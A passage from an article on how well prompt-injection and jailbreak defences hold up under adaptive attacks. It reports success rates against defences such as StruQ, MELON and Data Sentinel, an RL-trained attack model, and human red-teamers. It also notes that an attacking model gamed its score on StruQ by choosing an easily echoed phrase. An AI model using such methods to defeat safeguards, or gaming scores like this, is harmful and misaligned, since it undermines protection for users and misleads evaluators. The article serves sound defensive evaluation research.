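| Circuit breakers | Trains the model against harmful output | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
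| MELON | Repeats the task with a different request and compares the actions | 95% |

For comparison, fixed prompts had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues didn't use the same benchmarks for every defence, so the rates can't be compared between defences. The circuit-breakers result also supports Schwinn and Geisler's suspicion. An embedding attack should succeed at least as often as a text attack, yet the text attack succeeded every time and the original embedding attack less than 16% of the time. The two evaluations differed in other ways, but those differences don't obviously explain such a large reversal.

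Other comparisons in the paper work like the passive tests for images. An attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and, as expected, more often (95%) with full knowledge. On a selected set of tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers solved every task. The human results prove that the search missed working attacks, but they aren't a fair comparison of people and software, because more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and one success by any of them was enough.

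The attack on Data Sentinel shows that a flat curve can be misleading. Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to write attacks, rewarding it according to how well they worked. Its early attempts all scored badly, but it later found a few that partly worked and then improved rapidly. An evaluator who had stopped during the flat stretch could have wrongly concluded that the search had converged and the defence was robust.

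Automated attacks can also score well without succeeding. In an experiment on StruQ, an attacking model had to make the target model output a chosen phrase, but it could also choose the phrase. It learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This raised the score but provided little information about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

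Prompt injections are easier to score than jailbreaks because software can check whether an agent sent the forbidden email or deleted the file. For research meant to advance scientific understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, such as attacks limited to a fixed number of tokens. They acknowledge the objection that real attackers don't respect such limits, and that researchers may be right to work on the real problem even though progress is hard to measure. Narrower problems would at least let researchers build more test cases with known solutions, which evaluators could use to check an attack before trying it on a real defence.
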